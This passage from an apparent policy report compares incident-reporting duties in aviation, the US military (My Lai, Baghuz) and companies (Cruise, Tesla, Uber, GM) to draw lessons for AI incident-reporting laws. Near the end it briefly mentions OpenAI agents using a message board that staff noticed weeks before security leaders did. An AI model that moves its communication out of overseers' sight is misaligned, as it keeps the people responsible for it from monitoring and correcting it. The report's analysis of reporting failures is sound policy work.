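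The waiver alone can't explain the improvement, since the recipient changed at the same time and the main aviation organisations dropped their opposition. An older FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971, is a cleaner comparison. The FAA withdrew the scheme's immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically and the agency abandoned the scheme. But this account comes from the president of a business aviation association, who was arguing before Congress for immunity, and Eisenbraun gives no figures for the fall.

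In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish immunity, saying it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank report forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Supporters of immunity answered that abuses were few and that some of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about them in time. The two sides compromised by limiting immunity to the person who files the report.

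That compromise largely survives. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
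- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days.

The ten days begin when the pilot commits the violation, or when he or she "became aware or should have been aware" of it. The words "should have been aware" would be useful in AI clauses, most of which count from discovery. A developer that received an alert in June but didn't understand it until July could then be late even if it reported the day after understanding it.

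In the model, a waiver lowers R. If $5 million of the $20 million cost of reporting came from a penalty for the incident itself, waiving that penalty would reduce the loss needed to make reporting worthwhile from $66.7 million to $50 million. The law could still punish concealment in full. The aviation system also excludes accidents, which NASA passes on to investigators with the names attached. It doesn't replace any mandatory report, and it mainly collects near misses and small errors, which AI laws mostly leave out.

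Confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands by deleting a name and a flight number. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful description of an incident may identify the developer even after careful editing. Hiding which employee filed the report is more realistic, at least when many people knew about the incident. The people who read the reports also need to understand them. NASA staffs its system with active and retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and an AI equivalent would have to recruit engineers whom the developers also want to hire.

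Aviation and AI also differ in who can promise protection to people who report. Pilots fear losing a certificate that the FAA controls, so the FAA can offer them protection. AI engineers have no licence to lose and mostly fear their employer. The closest equivalent for them would be a rule, adopted by the company or imposed by law, against disciplining staff for honest mistakes that they promptly report.

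## Military reporting orders that were not carried out

Armed forces order people to make reports rather than relying on incentives, and a soldier who disobeys an order can face a court-martial. Two American cases show that such orders can still fail. US troops massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and the killings stayed hidden from Washington for a year. An air strike killed civilians near Baghuz in Syria in 2019, and the military had still not closed the case three years later. Official inquiries traced both cases through the chain of command in more detail than anyone has yet traced a warning inside an AI company.

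### What Directive 20-4 required

The US command in Vietnam (MACV) had an order on war crimes, Directive 20-4 of April 1967, in force at the time of My Lai. The Department of the Army (1970) reprinted it among the exhibits of its My Lai inquiry. The directive required anyone in the military who knew of an act "thought to be a war crime", or received a report of one, to tell his commanding officer as soon as practicable. Whoever discovered the crime also had to preserve evidence and note the witnesses. Photographers, medics, intelligence staff and military police had to make every effort to detect war crimes in the course of their work.

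Commanders who received a report of a probable war crime also had to send the facts to MACV's senior lawyer, the Staff Judge Advocate, who would notify an officer with the power to appoint an investigator.

A suspicion was enough to require a report, and both the witness and the commander could tell whom to notify. Reports were due "as soon as practicable," with no deadline in hours or days. An ordinary soldier could report only to his commanding officer, even if that officer had ordered the crime. The suspect's own division or brigade commander often had the power to appoint an investigator. The section on responsibilities set no penalty for failing to report.

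Other orders covered deaths that were not crimes. Units had to send an immediate "spot report" of any known death, including a civilian's, and commanders had to report civilian casualties to higher headquarters as a special matter. A general who believed that artillery had accidentally killed 20 villagers therefore still had to report the deaths.

### How the My Lai report lost its content

On the morning of March 16, 1968, soldiers of Task Force Barker, a battalion-sized unit in the 11th Brigade of the Americal Division, killed at least 175 civilians and possibly more than 400. In My Lai itself they met no resistance, and nearly all the dead were old men, women and children. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* gives the findings of the Army's later inquiry, led by Lieutenant General William Peers.

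The first serious report came from Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had landed several times to help villagers and try to stop the killing. Shortly before noon he told his company commander, Major Frederic Watke, what he had seen. Other pilots and crewmen confirmed his account, used the word "murder" and put the dead at more than 100. Watke took the allegation to Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who commanded the troops Thompson was accusing. Later that day Barker told Watke he could find nothing to support it. Watke thought Barker was lying, but waited until ten that night to tell his own battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Holladay.

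Watke and Holladay told a general the next morning. The division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, heard at about noon, a full day after Thompson had spoken up. The inquiry concluded that the two generals received a "muted version" that still included indiscriminate killing. The generals probably connected it with an earlier report that 20 to 28 civilians had died by accident.

Koster had Colonel Oran Henderson, the commander of the 11th Brigade, investigate his own men. Henderson heard Thompson's account in person. He then complimented a group of soldiers from the company on their performance and asked them together whether they had seen any atrocities. His two-page written report in April left Thompson out and concluded that 20 civilians had died accidentally.

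The table sets what people at each level knew against what they passed on.

| Level | What people there knew | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry company | Its captain had seen far more dead civilians than he reported | 20 to 28 civilians killed by artillery and helicopters |
| Task force | Barker had heard the pilots' allegation by early afternoon | A report of a hard-fought battle, with no civilian deaths |
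| Brigade | Henderson had seen bodies and questioned Thompson | 20 accidental deaths and no basis for Thompson's claims |
| Aviation unit | Watke and Holladay believed the pilots and later suspected a cover-up | A toned-down oral report, then nothing |
| Division | Koster knew of at least 20 dead and of an allegation of indiscriminate killing | Nothing to higher headquarters |
| US advisers to Vietnamese officials | A district chief had written that US troops killed more than 490 people | The allegation, but only to the accused division and brigade |

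Some reports moved up the chain quickly but in altered form. The inquiry's chapter on suppression, which the website Famous Trials reproduces, traces one. At 8:40 am the task force's log recorded 69 enemy dead inside the hamlet. About 50 minutes later, the brigade logged the same figure but attributed the deaths to artillery and gave the location as 600 metres outside the hamlet. The original entry would have brought the total killed by small-arms fire at one spot to 83, with few captured weapons and no casualties in the company, and a staff officer at division headquarters might well have asked how that was possible.

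Other people with a duty to report did not do so. An Army photographer and an Army reporter, neither of them under Barker's command, accompanied the company. The photographer kept his colour pictures of the killings and sold them to a publisher after he left the service. The reporter wrote a story praising the operation. Thompson also went to a chaplain, who told the division's chaplain, but neither chaplain reported the matter to a commander.

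Fear and guilt only partly explain this. Many witnesses were eager to talk when the inquiry reached them, but nobody with authority in the chain of command had asked them. The inquiry's members believed that serious questioning straight after the killings would have brought out everything.

The inquiry also found that Koster and his deputy probably thought they were hiding the accidental deaths of 20 to 28 people, when they were actually hiding a massacre. Anyone who withholds a report because the incident seems minor runs this risk, since it usually takes a proper investigation to establish how serious an incident was. OpenAI took the same risk when it ranked its 2026 cases by severity before warning the organisations affected.

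### What the directive could and could not have changed

The Peers inquiry criticised the order as well as the officers. The directives told soldiers only to report war crimes to their commanding officer, and did not make clear what to do if he had taken part in them or approved of them. The inquiry found that reporting failed even though some of the men had met this minimum obligation, and that the truth would probably have come out promptly if they had done more.

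A better-written directive might not have been enough, because the existing one already offered one way around Barker and Koster. It required any commander who received a report to send the facts to MACV's senior lawyer, and Watke commanded a company. He testified that he was reluctant to take the charge outside the division. Many soldiers in the brigade also lacked adequate training in how to report a war crime, so naming a second recipient in the directive might have made little difference to them.

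MACV reissued Directive 20-4 in May 1968, two months after the My Lai massacre and while the division was still concealing it. The new version again named only the commanding officer as the person a witness should report to. MACV could not correct this weakness because only an honest report of My Lai would have revealed it.

News of the killings reached Washington from outside the chain of command when Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier, reported them in a letter to the Secretary of Defense on March 29, 1969. *Volume I* of the inquiry's report includes the letter.

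The inquiry listed 28 officers, four of them already dead, whom it suspected of failures such as not reporting, suppressing information or not investigating properly. Few were punished severely. The Army demoted Koster by one rank, and it censured him and his deputy and took a medal from each. Time judged that this had ended their careers. A court-martial acquitted Henderson of covering up the massacre. Only Lieutenant William Calley was convicted, for the killings themselves. An officer deciding whether to stay silent in a later war would have learned that he might lose a promotion but probably wouldn't go to prison.

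### Baghuz: a case that never closed

On March 18, 2019, Islamic State (ISIS) fighters counterattacked a US-backed Syrian force near Baghuz. The American ground commander approved air strikes after repeated assurances that no civilians were in the area, but civilians were within the blast radius.

A Department of Defense (DoD) directive covered violations of the law of war, the international rules on how armed forces may fight. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Central Command and U.S. Special Operations Command Implementation* (2021), the version then in force required all military personnel to report possible violations for which there was credible information, and their commanders to pass the reports on immediately. The directive did not make clear who decided whether information was credible or how long that decision could take. Separate procedures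 for civilian casualties, which applied whether or not anyone had broken the law, set deadlines for deciding whether an allegation was credible and for completing a formal investigation.

Someone reported possible civilian casualties immediately after the strikes, and the military opened a review, as it should have. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), written by General Michael Garrett, found that both the credibility review and the formal investigation had missed their deadlines. Nobody then took the administrative steps to close the case, and it was still open when Garrett signed his summary in May 2022. The department's reports to Congress included only closed cases.

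If a reporting duty begins when an investigation closes, and nothing requires anyone to close it, the report can be delayed indefinitely. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap because it sets no time limit for triage.

People outside the unit's chain of command continued to raise the case. In August 2019 someone complained to the inspector general's hotline, which later closed the complaint as unsubstantiated. In November 2021 *The New York Times* reported that the military had hidden the strike. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed Garrett to review the case that month. Garrett's team of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. After the first findings, Austin told him to look further into how the military had handled reporting.

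Garrett agreed with the newspaper about the delays but disagreed on nearly everything else. He found no violation of the law of war and no evidence that anyone had missed a deadline to conceal something. He wrote that each decision was made by the person with authority to make it. He also rejected the argument that the system for investigating civilian casualties has an inherent conflict of interest, although he wanted clearer guidance.

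Common Dreams (2022) quoted a critic, apparently speaking for lower-ranking staff involved in the case, who objected to the word "delayed" and said, "We believe there was no reporting." Both descriptions are partly right, because reports existed inside the military but came late, while Congress, one of the intended recipients, had received none after three years. The duty to report to Congress went unmet whether or not someone meant to hide the strike, though intent matters a great deal for deciding whom to punish.

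The casualty figures are also in dispute. The Pentagon said the strikes killed 52 enemy fighters and four civilians and wounded 15 more civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the military had apparently counted every adult man as a fighter and had published nothing to support doing so. If the military counts this way, a strike that kills only men would be recorded as having no civilian casualties, and nothing would have to be reported under the civilian-casualty rules. Outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon classified the full review and released only a short summary.

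### Commanders with a stake in the report

In 2020 an Australian inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton reported credible information that the country's special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. Patrols had sent their superiors reports that used standard phrases to make killings look lawful, and officers tended to dismiss complaints from Afghan villagers as enemy propaganda or attempts to get compensation. In 1968 Henderson had also dismissed the claim that US troops had shot hundreds of villagers as enemy propaganda. An outsider helped bring the Australian killings to light too, a sociologist who heard accounts of them while studying the culture of the special forces.

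At My Lai and in Afghanistan, the reports had to pass through people whom an honest version would have damaged. The evidence for this at Baghuz is weaker. Garrett denied any structural conflict, and the public summary does not identify who delayed the overdue reports. Ordinary neglect would explain the missed deadlines just as well. That would still be worrying, because a clause could fail through neglect in any busy organisation, even if nobody there wanted to hide anything.

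People who failed to report risked little punishment in both American cases. The Pentagon disciplined nobody over Baghuz, and the My Lai officers lost rank and medals only because the massacre had become a public scandal. The people who finally exposed these cases wrote to a cabinet secretary, called a hotline or spoke to a newspaper instead of using the reporting route set out in the orders.

### Cases where the chain worked

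Reports do sometimes reach the right people. On May 3, 2023, a US strike in north-west Syria targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader, and reports soon surfaced that it might have killed a civilian. According to its *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed the allegation and ordered a formal investigation 34 days after the strike. It published the outcome about a year later. The process was slow, and press attention may have helped, but the case moved from allegation to public finding without a whistleblower or a special review.

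Broader evidence suggests better compliance than the scandals do. The inspector general concluded in 2021 that Central Command had reported most but not all alleged violations of the law of war to the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The published version redacts the figures. The first step in reporting also worked at Baghuz, where someone raised the alarm immediately.

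GAO's *DOD Law of War Policies* (2024), an audit by the investigative agency of the US Congress, found no substantiated case of reprisal against anyone who had reported a violation in Africa or the Middle East between 2013 and 2022. This is limited evidence that reporting was safe, because the inspector general had recorded only one case in those ten years in which people alleged such a reprisal. Commanders may rarely have punished anyone for reporting, or those who feared punishment may have neither reported nor complained.

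### The present law-of-war rules

DoD Directive 2311.01, revised in July 2020, corrects several faults of the older orders. A unit commander who learns of an alleged violation must assess whether it rests on credible information, meaning information a reasonable commander would think accurate enough to deserve further review. If it does, the commander must report it immediately, without first deciding whether a violation took place. If it does not, the commander must still send the allegation to the combatant commander, who runs all US forces in a region, and explain the reason for doubting it. Under this rule, Barker could not have ended the matter by announcing that he had found nothing, because he would have had to report that in writing to the combatant commander.

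The rule works only if commands adopt it, and in late 2023 US Africa Command was still using an instruction last updated in 2014. Its officials decided whether an allegation was credible only after a formal investigation had ended, and they did not follow the directive's requirements for forwarding allegations they rejected. GAO pointed out that the credibility decision should come first, since an allegation that justifies a formal investigation is already credible enough to report. Officials responded that other priorities had come first.

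The inspector general criticised Central Command for failing to report an allegation. A Central Command official replied that the commander, not the person complaining, decides what is credible. The inspector general accepted that the older directive was ambiguous, but argued that a commander who must report immediately cannot take weeks or months to reject an allegation. The same dispute could arise over the word "discovery" in AI incident-reporting clauses.

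Training has improved less than the text. The inspector general's staff read 15 briefings on the law of war from special operations units:

- Ten mentioned no alternative to the chain of command, such as a military lawyer, the military police or an inspector general.
- Eight did not make clear that troops must also report violations by allies and enemies.
- Four contained no guidance on reporting at all.

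Joint Staff officials observed four major exercises in 2019 and 2020, none of which required staff to respond to a violation that had already happened. A soldier trained from most of the briefings would have known of only one recipient for a report, as a soldier at My Lai did.

Poor records make it hard to tell how many reports go missing. GAO collected 47 allegations against US personnel from 2012 to 2022, 46 of them in Central Command's region. Central Command could not produce nine of those. The task force fighting ISIS in Iraq and Syria had records of only two of the 17 allegations that GAO obtained from other parts of the Defense Department. Africa Command had one allegation for the period, although officials said it had carried out more than 200 strikes since 2017.

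These gaps are in record-keeping, so they do not measure the share of allegations that were reported. An allegation missing from one office's files may have reached the right people at the time. GAO treated 47 as a minimum and could not estimate the true number. It recommended a central system for the records, and the department agreed.

### Civilian harm after the 2022 plan

Most civilian deaths in war do not involve a violation of the law, so they need separate reporting rules. The Independent reports that scrutiny of strikes such as the one at Baghuz prompted Austin to order a plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm. The department published the plan in August 2022. In December 2023 it issued DoD Instruction 3000.17, which set standing policy on civilian harm for the whole department.

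The plan was due to take full effect by the end of 2025. In May 2026 the inspector general found that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Intercept (2026). A critic quoted in the article blamed the Trump administration for cutting the staff and money for the work. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general also warned that the department may not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the department had not yet made final decisions about the programme and remained committed to meeting its legal obligations.

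The cuts were more serious because they came while the Pentagon was facing questions about civilian deaths in the war with Iran. A reporting rule can stay in force after the people who receive and assess the reports have gone. A unit may then comply fully by reporting on time, while nobody has time to read its report. California and the EU could also have too few people to read reports if AI developers begin to file them in large numbers.

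### When an autonomous or AI-enabled system fails

The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Designers must reduce the chance and the consequences of failures, and certain weapons need realistic testing and approval by senior officials before the military fields them. The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020, add that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

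These are mainly duties to prevent and stop failures. When a system fails anyway, much of the duty to report comes from the general rules on the law of war, civilian harm and accidents, and those rules don't fit software well. Suppose targeting software labels a family's truck as a rocket launcher, and a commander reasonably relies on it and orders a deadly strike. The deaths belong in a civilian-harm report but need not go into a law-of-war report because, as GAO notes, civilian casualties are not in themselves a violation. Garrett reasoned similarly about Baghuz, where the commander had relied, through no fault of his own, on data that was "not fully accurate". Clearing the commander may be fair, but an inquiry into whether a person broke the law can end there without establishing why the data was wrong or which other units are using the same source.

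A near miss can go unreported even more easily. If an operator notices that the software has mislabelled a truck and cancels the strike, there is no death or violation of the law of war to report. But the software may make the same mistake the next day with a less attentive operator.

Neither GAO's audit nor the inspector general's 2021 evaluation gives a figure for incidents involving AI-enabled or autonomous systems. GAO had to omit the details of its 47 allegations from the public version because the Pentagon had classified them, so readers cannot tell whether any involved such a system. The two audits therefore provide no public evidence on whether units report incidents involving these systems. Audits of military cyber incidents provide closer evidence, because auditors could compare the reports units filed with what the rules required.

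## Corporate reporting duties that were broken or met late

Companies that make automated driving systems already have to report AI-related crashes by a deadline to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, so their record is the closest precedent for AI developers. NHTSA fined Cruise, a robotaxi company, for omitting a crucial fact from its reports, and has been investigating Tesla for sending reports months late. Uber's 2016 data breach and General Motors' faulty ignition switch have less to do with AI, but courts and investigators established in unusual detail how those two companies came to stay silent.

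### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to named companies in June 2021. It covers automated driving systems, such as the software that drives a robotaxi, and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and brake but needs an attentive driver.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A company has five calendar days from receiving notice of a crash on a public road to report it, if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end and the crash had one of these results:

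- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag went off
- a vehicle needed towing (for automated driving systems only)

Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems go into a monthly report. A company that lacks some of the details after five days must send what it has and update the report later.

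The company doesn't have to decide whether its system caused the crash or whether the crash increased some wider risk, so it has much less to judge than under SB 53's deception category. The order also counts the deadline from "notice", which it defines as information from any source and in any form, including news stories, lawsuits and vehicle data, whether or not the company has verified it. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by investigating slowly, as a developer might under a clause that counts from "discovery".

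Earlier versions required faster reporting. For the most serious crashes, companies had to file one report within a day and another on the tenth day. NHTSA (2021) explained that the first report was meant to alert the agency to crashes that might need immediate follow-up, and the second to give the company time to gather information. Both deadlines applied when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in 2023.

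Each day a report is late counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $27,874. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, which a company could reach with 100 reports that were each 50 days late. SB 53 caps its fine at $1 million per violation, however late the report is.

Crashes are also easier to count than most AI incidents, because they leave damaged cars and often a police report. Even so, NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes misreported driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa.

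### What Cruise left out

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

The dates in the table come from NHTSA's *Consent Order* and from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

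| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2, night | A contractor at the scene photographs a trail of blood behind the car |
| October 3, 3:45 am | An engineer posts on the company's incident channel that the car dragged the pedestrian |
| October 3, later | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video, then files a one-day report that omits the dragging |
| October 11 | Cruise files its ten-day report, which also omits the dragging |
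| October 24 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends Cruise's driverless permit |
| November 3 | Cruise files an updated report that describes the dragging for the first time |

Cruise met both of its original deadlines but left out the dragging, the most important post-crash detail. NHTSA asks on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so checking only the dates would have missed the failure. NHTSA did have the video, which makes it hard to argue that Cruise kept the agency entirely uninformed. But a written report that omits the worst part of an accident is of little use to anyone who relies on it without watching the video.

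Cruise detected the dragging before it briefed officials on October 3. Its computers had the full video ready at 2:14 am but notified nobody until 6:28, when they had processed the rest of the car's data. By the time the briefings began, more than 100 employees had been in meetings or channels where colleagues shared news of the dragging, including some of the people who gave the briefings. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) describes some of the other briefers learning about it "on the fly" while they watched the video with officials.

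### Motive and carelessness at Cruise

Cruise and General Motors, its majority owner, hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence it had seen did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them.

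The first news stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the human driver. Senior staff became preoccupied with correcting this, and one executive wrote overnight that the company was "under siege". For the next day's briefings, staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Nobody pointed out the dragging to the DMV. Bad internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and some DMV officials had looked away in shock. The DMV later said that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

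Cruise staff showed reporters a clip that stopped before the company's car hit the pedestrian, and they kept giving the press incomplete facts after they had the full video. Cruise's leaders conceded this but said they had believed they owed the media less than they owed regulators.

Quinn Emanuel's explanation is plausible for the briefings but weaker for the written reports, because a poor video connection can't explain what was left out of them. Cruise also had eight days between the first report and the second. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. The firm was also working for the companies it was investigating, although it criticized them harshly.

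In November 2024 the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and had agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in exchange for a deferred prosecution. Companies sometimes accept such terms to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove what any particular employee intended. Still, it differs from Quinn Emanuel's finding and is stronger evidence about the written reports, because Cruise had a strong incentive to keep the wording mild.

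### What the omission cost

In September 2024, almost a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to a consent order that required it to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and put it under two years of supervision. Every 90 days Cruise had to report how far its cars had driven, which traffic laws they had broken, how it had changed their software and how it was measuring their safety. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order doesn't give the number of reports Cruise reviewed, so an error rate can't be calculated from it.

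California's utilities regulator, which licenses taxi services, separately complained that Cruise had given it incomplete information. Fortune (2024) reported that the regulator could fine Cruise up to $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. They settled for $112,500.

These fines were small compared with the consequences of the suspension. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024). Its chief executive and its chief product officer resigned in November 2023, and the company then laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

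The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension: how the car behaved and Cruise's failure to disclose it. The losses therefore can't all be attributed to the omission. But Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and in the weeks before it, Cruise's staff had been talking to the DMV about expanding the fleet.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the Standing General Order. NHTSA (2025) had found that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports "several months or more" after the crashes happened. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and the others over time. It told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the fault.

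NHTSA's first list of questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), is dated September 25 and has 123 suspected late reports attached. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) puts the total number of reports Tesla has filed at nearly 4,000, about 85% of the industry's total. About 3% of Tesla's reports are therefore on NHTSA's list. That share excludes any crashes Tesla never reported, because the list covers only reports that were filed.

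Tesla's explanation could mean two different things. NHTSA's preliminary information was that faulty modules may have stopped some cars from sending data to Tesla. If no data arrived and Tesla did not learn of the crash another way, it had no notice and the deadline had not started. But the agency also understood that some of the data sources Tesla used to find reportable crashes had not been identifying them as intended, and that Tesla had gone back to process this "older data". In that case, Tesla may already have had the information, and a definition of notice that includes electronic vehicle reports would probably cover it. The difference could be worth a lot of money to Tesla because the fines accumulate daily.

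The Medicare break-in raises the same question for OpenAI, since the evidence was in its logs before anyone there found it.

NHTSA sent Tesla revised questions on October 10. The September version had cited allegations that Tesla was not reporting some crashes it knew about from customers' claims, and had demanded a list of those crashes. NHTSA dropped that demand and asked instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't corroborate. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla attributed to a drunk driver. The order requires companies to act on unverified allegations. However, its definition of notice mentions alleged facts about the crash and its consequences, but not the allegation that the driving system was engaged, so a company could try to read it narrowly.

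Tesla sent its first answers on November 21, 2025, the day they were due. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity". It argued that they would show competitors how its cars transmit data and how it finds and investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the company. Some of this may be a trade secret, but an outsider would need the same information to judge whether the fault explains the delays.

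NHTSA has not announced a finding or a penalty. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, which followed Lambert's reporting in September 2026, describes the investigation as still open, more than a year after it began.

Even when Tesla reports a crash, the public learns little about it. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was on a road its system was designed for, and the written crash description. Lambert found that Tesla redacts the description in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. He has been matching the remaining details, such as the city, month and time, with local news stories. Two of the crashes he identified this way were fatal collisions in Arizona and Florida in October 2025, after Teslas had stopped on busy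 freeways. Tesla had reported both to NHTSA, but local coverage had treated them as ordinary accidents.

### Uber's 2016 breach

In November 2016 two hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had taken data on the company's customers and drivers. The data covered about 57 million people and included some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and was investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach.

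Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. It did not tell the FTC or the people whose data the hackers had taken. Uber kept the breach secret for a year, until Dara Khosrowshahi, who had since become chief executive, disclosed it in November 2017 and dismissed Sullivan.

In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the signed agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *United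 States v. Sullivan* and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The hackers told Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, about the breach themselves, so the company didn't have to detect it or escalate it to a senior executive. Sullivan should have reported it but didn't. He was convicted of obstruction and concealment, and was not charged with missing a notification deadline. A security chief who stays silent about an incident when no agency is investigating the company would be harder to prosecute on the same grounds. Security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic now have less of that protection, because the European AI Office has been asking both companies about incidents since the summer of 2026, and several US states have been asking OpenAI.

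### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a jolt could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and power steering and disabling the air bags. GM recalled the first of the cars in February 2014, more than a decade after engineers first encountered problems with the switch. A compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the defect.

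US law required GM to tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it existed. Under such a rule, a company doesn't have to report if it never makes that determination. The Standing General Order's definition of notice avoids this weakness.

GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. His 2014 report to the board traced the information through a long series of engineers, investigators, lawyers and committees:

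- Early on, engineers classed the stalling as a matter of customer convenience because drivers could still steer. They did not realise that the air bags would fail too, so they saw no urgency and turned down fixes as too expensive.
- In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger one but did not change the part number. Colleagues who later tried to work out why newer cars had fewer failures could find no difference in the parts.
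- In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash connected the switch with the air bags that had not opened. GM had his report in its files, but its investigators took years to make the same connection.

Valukas found that GM committees discussed the defect but nobody took charge of it. He found no single decision to hide it. Staff used the term "GM nod" for agreeing to a plan in a meeting with no intention of carrying it out, and "GM salute" for crossing one's arms and pointing at others to show that they were responsible.

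An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in 2010, finally solved the puzzle in 2013 by taking apart old and new switches and finding that they differed.

Valukas's account of scattered information describes the early years well, but it understates GM's fault in the last two, when some staff had put the information together. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that some of its staff had known from about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable air bags, and that the company had not told NHTSA for some 20 months.

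Some OpenAI staff noticed its agents' message board weeks before the company's security leaders knew about it. OpenAI's handling of the board in 2026 looks more like the early years of the GM case than like the Uber case.

### The four cases compared

The table places each failure at one of the six steps from detection to complete description.

| Case | Step that failed | Who exposed it | Main penalties | Timing |
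|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Complete description | California's DMV, after hearing from another agency | $1.5 million (NHTSA) and $500,000 (criminal) | 12 and 13 months after the crash |
| Tesla | Detection, by its own account | NHTSA, from the dates on the reports | None announced | Inquiry open since August 2025 |
| Uber | Judgement | A new chief executive | $148 million (states); probation and $50,000 for Sullivan | 22 months and six and a half years after the breach |
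| GM | Recognition and escalation, then notification | An engineer working for a victim's family | $35 million (NHTSA) and $900 million (criminal) | 3 and 19 months after the recall |

A rule that fixes one of these failures may not fix the others. Daily fines give Tesla a reason to find its data faults sooner, but they would not have changed Cruise's reports, which were on time. Naming a responsible officer might have helped at GM, but Uber had such an officer, and he kept the breach secret.

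Uber's case is the only one of the four that someone inside the company disclosed, and he was a newcomer who had taken no part in the original decision. In the other three, the evidence came from someone who could compare the company's account with something else, such as another agency's information, the date of a crash or a dismantled switch. This favours sending reports to more than one recipient and letting the recipients share information. California allows Cal OES to share AI incident reports with other agencies but doesn't require it to.

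The largest penalties were for deception and harm more than for late reporting. GM paid NHTSA $35 million, which was then the maximum fine for a late defect report and equal to about two hours of GM's revenue. The $900 million GM paid separately settled criminal charges that included defrauding customers.

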